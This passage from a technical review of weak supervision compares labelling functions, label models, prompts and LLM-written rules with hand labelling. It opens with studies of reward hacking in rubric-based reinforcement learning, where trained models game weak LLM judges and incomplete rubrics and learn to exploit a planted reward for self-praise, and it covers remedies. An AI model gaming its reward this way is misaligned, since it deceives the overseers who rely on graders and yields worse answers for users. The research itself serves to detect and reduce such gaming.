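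A rubric can fail in the same way as the citation score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a much stronger one marked the model's answers to separate medical questions. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were merely too strict, it would give lower marks throughout, which wouldn't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

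A bad answer can get a high mark by fooling the judge or by satisfying an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure the first, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge on which three stronger judges all disagreed with it. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

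The second kind of failure remained even with the strong judge. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

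A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention but hard to list all the ways it could mislead. After training, answers met 42.5% of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the other kind. They also became longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting.

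In both studies, the evidence for gaming comes from comparing judges, and all the judges are language models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause certain by planting a flaw. They added half a point to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the flaw, after 68 to 478 steps.

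The model found a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It took longer when the feature was rarer in good answers, probably because ordinary training discouraged it. On a medical test, training without a planted flaw raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a planted reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### What reduces gaming

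The most direct remedy is a stronger judge, which cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. But a stronger judge takes more computation and can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Another option is to stop training before quality falls. The training score keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no extra judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges' scores peaked.

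Other researchers change the rubric. Some have added criteria against tricks such as including self-praise in an answer, but these criteria cover only the tricks someone has noticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair flaws in a rubric before training begins.

Yang and colleagues instead remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All answers to the same question face the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, if three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A second version therefore groups similar criteria and removes them together.

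For the eight-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score at any point in training hardly changed. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept.

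## Checking whether the rules were worth writing

Even if rules make a model more accurate, writing them may not have been a good use of time. Spending the same hours on labelling might have produced a more accurate model, and a language model might label the texts directly for a few dollars. Most published experiments leave out at least one of these comparisons.

### A fair test

A fair test gives each approach the same amount of human time. For the rules, that time includes reading examples, writing and correcting the rules, and labelling any data used to tune them.

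The time needed to label validation examples is easy to overlook. In a widely used benchmark, the married-couples task has 2,801 of them. At ten seconds each, the rate assumed in the Snorkel workshop comparison, labelling them would take 7.8 hours, about three times as long as the workshop's participants had to write their labelling functions.

Four systems belong in the comparison:

- a model trained with the rules
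- an ordinary classifier trained on as many labels as people can produce in the same time, including the validation labels
- a language model that labels each input directly
- a model trained with both the rules and the labels.

All four need the same test set, which should play no part in tuning, and several random starts.

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design with 36 participants in four groups of nine. One group labelled texts by hand and another wrote functions in Snorkel. The other two used DALL, in which people build functions from menus while a language model suggests labels and further functions. Everyone labelled opinions about food in 370 restaurant reviews and then worked on 10,000 short texts. One DALL group could reuse its functions from the first task in the second, which is rarely possible with hand labels. GPT-3.5 also labelled the texts without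 human help.

DALL was about as accurate as the alternatives, or more accurate, and took much less time. But it combines functions, a language model and a method for choosing which texts to check, so we can't tell from the comparison how much time the functions saved. The study measured the accuracy of the labels but not of a model trained on them.

### Labelling words or documents

Druck and colleagues timed three people as they labelled 100 words and 100 documents for each of three tasks, such as separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs. The team used the labelled words to train a classifier through generalized expectation, and the labelled documents to train another with entropy regularization, which also uses unlabelled text. Everyone labelled the words first, so any benefit from practice went to the documents. The program also chose the most useful documents during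 labelling, while the list of words was fixed.

Labelling words was 3.7 times faster on average than labelling documents, and the final models were 1.0 point more accurate. The difference was much larger at the start. On the IBM and Mac posts, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%.

Three people are too few to show how much the benefit varies, and all three tasks had topics with distinctive words. In an earlier draft, Druck and colleagues mention that several other users didn't know enough about the topics to finish labelling either words or documents. Those users' results aren't included in the averages.

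The larger experiments in the same paper, which simulated the person doing the labelling, help show when labelling words is worthwhile. The third column below gives the number of documents someone could label in the time it takes to go through the words, based on the measured speed. The last column gives the number of labelled documents that produced the same accuracy as the labelled words.

| Task | Words offered | Documents in the same time | Documents needed to match |
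|---|---|---|---|
| University web pages | 100 | 27 | 20 |
| Film reviews | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| Company web pages by industry | 175 | 47 | 60 |
| Real and simulated vehicles | 100 | 27 | 80 |
| Baseball and hockey | 50 | 14 | 40 |
| 20 newsgroups | 500 | 135 | 300 |

Words do better on five of these six tasks and on eight of all nine, but the margin is small for film reviews and company pages. The simulated person also used the true labels to decide which words to accept, so a real person might do worse.

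### Counting the validation labels

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined methods for training on noisy labels produced by rules. These methods relied on clean validation labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the researchers also trained on those clean labels, most of the methods' advantage disappeared, even with only five clean examples per class.

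*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) replied that the usual test tasks are too easy and their labelling functions often poorly written. It introduced tasks with more and rarer classes, specialist subjects and several languages, along with more carefully written functions. In many of these settings, an ordinary classifier needed over 1,000 labelled examples to match the functions.

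The two results are compatible because a few labels help much more on an easy task than on a hard one. But labelling 1,000 examples at ten seconds each takes only 2.8 hours. That would be a better use of time than spending a day writing functions, unless labelling requires an expert who needs several minutes per example.

### Label models against a majority vote

*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 22 datasets, many with ready-made labelling functions, so researchers can change the label model or end model while keeping the functions fixed. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) used three of WRENCH's text tasks and found that majority vote was the best way to combine the original functions on all three when the end model was RoBERTa, a pretrained network.

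*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with automatically generated label functions. The table shows the end model's weighted F1, the average of F1 across classes weighted by class size, in percent. Dawid–Skene is an older label model designed to merge answers from several human labellers.

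| Way of merging votes | Film reviews | Financial comments | User requests, 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.6 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Weighted majority vote | 75.7 | 53.5 | 60.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 74.8 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 75.5 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| Snorkel | 75.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

The more complex methods beat the majority vote in only three of 12 comparisons, one of them by 0.1 points. Dawid–Skene's gain on financial comments and FlyingSquid's loss on user requests are both large enough to matter. A majority vote is easy to run, so any test of a label model should include one.

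### When the end model beats its rules

An end model can label inputs that no rule votes on and correct labels that the rules got wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions for both. Roughly, inputs with wrong or missing labels must resemble inputs with correct labels, and the end model must treat similar inputs alike.

Suppose 500 emails fall into five groups of 100, and the end model can tell the groups apart but not the emails within a group. The rules label 100 emails wrongly, so the labels are 80% accurate wherever the mistakes fall. If there are 20 mistakes in each group, the correct label is still the most common one in every group, and the end model gets all 500 emails right. If all 100 mistakes are in one group, such as emails containing "feel free to call", the end model learns the mistake and gets only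 400 right.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models were usually more accurate than the weaker models, but less accurate than when they were trained on correct labels. Pretraining probably helps, because the strong model has already learned a lot about the task before it is trained on any labels.

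A model can learn from rules in the same way. In experiments by Druck and colleagues, the trained classifier beat a direct vote of the labelled words on eight of nine tasks, whether the words were chosen using the true labels or came from the more realistic list.

But Lam and colleagues' end model scored higher than the merged labels on only two of 11 datasets. On user requests, the merged labels had a weighted F1 of 72.0 where at least one function voted, while the end model scored 57.5 on test texts. Many of the functions were classifiers that used the whole text, and the end model was a small network, so it could add little. In such cases, it may be better to run the functions on new inputs and use their merged votes directly.

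### Prompts as labelling functions

A question to a language model can serve as a labelling function. Smith and colleagues give the example "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" The function votes for spam if the model answers yes and abstains otherwise. The question covers many phrasings that would be tedious to list in code.

Replacing a written rule with a prompt also introduces new mistakes. One existing function searched YouTube comments for variations of "check out". All its votes were correct, and it found 45% of the spam. A prompt asking whether the comment contained those words found 58%, but only 76% of its votes were correct, partly because the model also accepted phrases with a similar meaning.

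Smith and colleagues rewrote all the functions for three WRENCH tasks as prompts. The table shows results for T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. The direct question is a prompt for the answer itself, for example whether a comment is spam.

| Method | YouTube spam, accuracy | Text-message spam, F1 | Married couples, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original functions, then end model | 94.9 | 92.4 | 37.9 |
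| Direct question, no training | 55.6 | 34.0 | 63.0 |
| Direct question, then end model | 58.7 | 83.2 | 41.5 |
| Several prompts, merged, then end model | 92.0 | 91.8 | 62.9 |

Smith and colleagues report that prompts beat the original functions by 7.1 points on average. All of that gain comes from the married-couples task, since the prompts did slightly worse on both spam tasks. On the married-couples task, one direct question did as well as the combination of nine prompts, a label model and an end model.

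On the spam tasks, several prompts worked far better than one question, probably because "spam" is vague and the separate questions specify what counts as spam. The end model also raised the direct question's F1 from 34.0 to 83.2 on text messages, but it lowered the score on the married-couples task, where results varied widely between runs.

Language models tend to favour one answer whatever the text, so prompts need a correction. Smith and colleagues measured this tendency on empty inputs and adjusted the answers to compensate. For T0++, the adjustment raised F1 on married couples from 44.9 to 62.9 but lowered accuracy on YouTube spam from 95.4% to 92.0%, so someone deciding whether to use it would need some labels.

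### Functions written by a language model

A language model can write labelling functions that run without it, so it doesn't have to answer questions about every text. Guan, Chen and Koudas built DataSculpt to do this in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023). In each run, DataSculpt shows a language model 50 texts and asks it to label each one and give keywords or text patterns that indicate the label. Each keyword or pattern becomes a function.

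The model's own labels for these texts also show how accurate it would be if it labelled everything directly. The table compares GPT-4 with the experts who wrote the WRENCH functions. The coverage figures are for the training texts, and the last three columns give accuracy, all in percent.

| Task | Coverage, experts | Coverage, GPT-4 | End model, experts' functions | End model, GPT-4's functions | GPT-4 labelling directly |
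|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 87.7 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 97.2 | 76.1 | 80.1 | 95.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 93.0 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 97.6 |
| News topics | 69.1 | 59.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 93.2 |
| Types of question | 95.1 | 40.1 | 58.9 | 56.5 | 78.4 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 85.6 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 43.8 | 57.2 |
| Relations in web text | 100.0 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

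GPT-4's labelling functions were about as good as the experts' on tasks that need only general knowledge. They were worse on chemicals and proteins, where they covered less than a third of the texts. But on all seven tasks, GPT-4's direct labels were more accurate than the end model trained on its functions. The direct labels cover only 250 training texts per task, so their narrow lead over the experts' functions on chemicals and proteins could be chance, but the other leads are too large for that. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would probably have larger leads.

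The end model may explain part of the gap. Guan and colleagues used logistic regression on BERT features and got 88.7% on YouTube spam. Smith and colleagues got 94.9% with the same expert functions, using a majority vote and RoBERTa.

DataSculpt also needs many labels. It discards any function that is less than 60% accurate on a labelled validation set. For news topics, that set contains 12,000 examples, which would take 33 hours to label at ten seconds each and could be used to train a model directly. Without the filter, GPT-3.5's functions scored 69.1% instead of 79.4% on film reviews, and 80.2% instead of 87.9% on YouTube spam.

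Lam and colleagues' system, EXPONA, generates three kinds of function. The first kind is short programs that GPT-4.1 writes from a description of the task. The other two are small classifiers, one using word counts and the other using BERT features. They are trained on a few labelled "seed" examples and abstain when their confidence is low. EXPONA keeps the functions that are most accurate on the seed examples.

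The table compares it with a small network trained only on the seed examples and with two other systems in which a language model writes the functions. *The Alchemist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) generates programs from a task description. The scores are weighted F1 percentages on test texts.

| Dataset | Seed labels | Trained on seed labels only | Alchemist | DataSculpt | EXPONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
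| YouTube spam | 18 | 71.3 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 87.0 |
| Text-message spam | 77 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 97.6 |
| Financial comments | 87 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 241 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| User requests | 337 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| Film reviews | 375 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Clickbait | 480 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Paper abstracts | 503 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 75.3 | 86.9 |
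| Yelp reviews | 570 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 36.6 | 85.3 |
| Medical papers | 750 | 80.6 | 76.6 | 68.5 | 80.6 |
| News topics | 1,800 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 82.7 |

Training on the seed labels alone beat Alchemist on seven of the 11 datasets and DataSculpt on ten. DataSculpt's Yelp result looks unreliable, since Guan and colleagues reported 86.9% accuracy there with GPT-3.5 and a much larger validation set. EXPONA never did worse than the seed labels, but its median gain was only 2.2 points. Its two large gains were on datasets with fewer than 100 labels.

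The programs from GPT-4.1 contributed little on some tasks. On user requests, the word-count classifiers alone scored 59.5 in a separate test, and the full system scored 59.8. On financial comments, the scores were 51.4 and 61.2, so the other functions clearly helped there. Lam and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 as a direct labeller, which would have been the most useful comparison for someone choosing a method today.

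Programs can also replace a language model that grades other models' answers. In *Time to Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model writes grading programs once, and the programs then score answers at a small fraction of the usual cost. They are easier to inspect than a model's judgements, but they can check only qualities that code can measure.

### Mistakes that prompts share

Several prompts to the same language model could easily break the independence assumption of simple label models, because a comment that causes a wrong answer to one prompt may also cause a wrong answer to another.

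Smith and colleagues measured how often two prompts gave the same wrong label. This rate needs a baseline, because even independent prompts sometimes make the same mistake. If two prompts are each 80% accurate and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of items. A rate of 12% would mean their mistakes are strongly related.

T0++'s answers to different prompts disagreed fairly often and shared relatively few mistakes. Answers from Babbage, a smaller GPT-3 model, were strongly correlated, and for many prompts Babbage gave the same answer whatever the text. On text messages, the end model trained on Babbage's answers to 73 prompts labelled every test message as spam, although only 13% were.

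Shared mistakes can badly violate the assumption that mistakes are independent. The T0++ results show that a label model that assumes independence can still work well, but not that the mistakes were independent. A small labelled set is enough to compare the actual rate of shared mistakes with the rate expected if they were independent.

Functions written in code can share mistakes too. EXPONA trains many classifiers on overlapping samples of the same seed labels, which may explain why FlyingSquid did so badly on user requests. Using 40 functions of each kind instead of 20 raised coverage of those requests but lowered label quality.

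Using different language models for the votes should help, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues' merged verifiers beat an unweighted average. But the studies of language-model judges described earlier found that different models on a panel still share preferences.

### What each approach costs

Prompting a language model costs more as the collection grows, because the model has to answer each function's prompt for every text. With 73 functions and 4,571 text messages, Smith and colleagues needed 333,683 answers. If the model writes the functions instead, running them on more texts costs almost nothing, because the model is no longer needed.

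The table gives the cost of labelling 1,000 texts. The GPT-3 figures are for the text-message and married-couple tasks, at 2022 prices for Curie, a mid-sized model.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Labelling by hand, ten seconds each | 2.8 hours of a person's time |
| One direct question per text, GPT-3 Curie | $0.18 to $0.51 |
| Nine or 73 prompts per text, GPT-3 Curie | $5.40 to $15.95 |
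| EXPONA's functions, GPT-4.1 | $0.005 to $0.130 |

Human time usually matters more than these fees. EXPONA's 1,800 seed labels for news topics would take a person five hours, while the language model would cost at most about $12 for all 96,000 training texts. One person could label all 4,571 text messages in under 13 hours, so a small collection may not justify 73 labelling functions of any kind.

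For a new classification task, it makes sense to first label a few hundred examples and test how well a language model classifies them. If it is accurate enough and affordable, rules may be unnecessary. Rules are more useful when the collection is very large, the texts can't leave the organization, or the language model lacks the specialist knowledge that the rules contain.

### Signs of failure

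Many failures are visible before the final test. The table covers all four families, including problems from earlier sections.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the validation labels does as well as the full system | The rules add little to the labels | Label more examples, or train on both |
| A constraint's multiplier stays at zero | The model already meets the target on average | Use a stricter target or a narrower constraint feature |
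| A multiplier keeps growing | The constraints conflict, or no distribution can meet them | Allow slack or charge a penalty |
| The averages match, but nearly every input gets the same label | The model has found the flat solution | Add labelled words or separate targets for several groups |
| The rule score rises, but accuracy on a few labelled examples doesn't | The rules leave many wrong answers unpenalized | Add rules for the mistakes that remain, and stop training earlier |
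| A majority vote beats the label model | The functions share mistakes, or there are too few overlapping votes | Use the majority vote, and remove near-copies |
| More functions raise coverage but lower accuracy | The new functions are redundant or unreliable | Check each one on labelled examples, and let it abstain more often |
| One class gets almost no votes | Its signs are hard to describe | Label examples of that class, or make it the default when no function votes |
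| The end model does worse than the merged votes | It is too simple, or the functions already use the same information | Try a stronger pretrained model, or use the votes directly |
| Results change a lot between random starts | There are too few reliable labels, or training is unstable | Report the average of several runs, and label more examples |
| A language model does better by labelling directly | It knows more than the rules express | Use its labels to train a smaller model if running it on every input costs too much |
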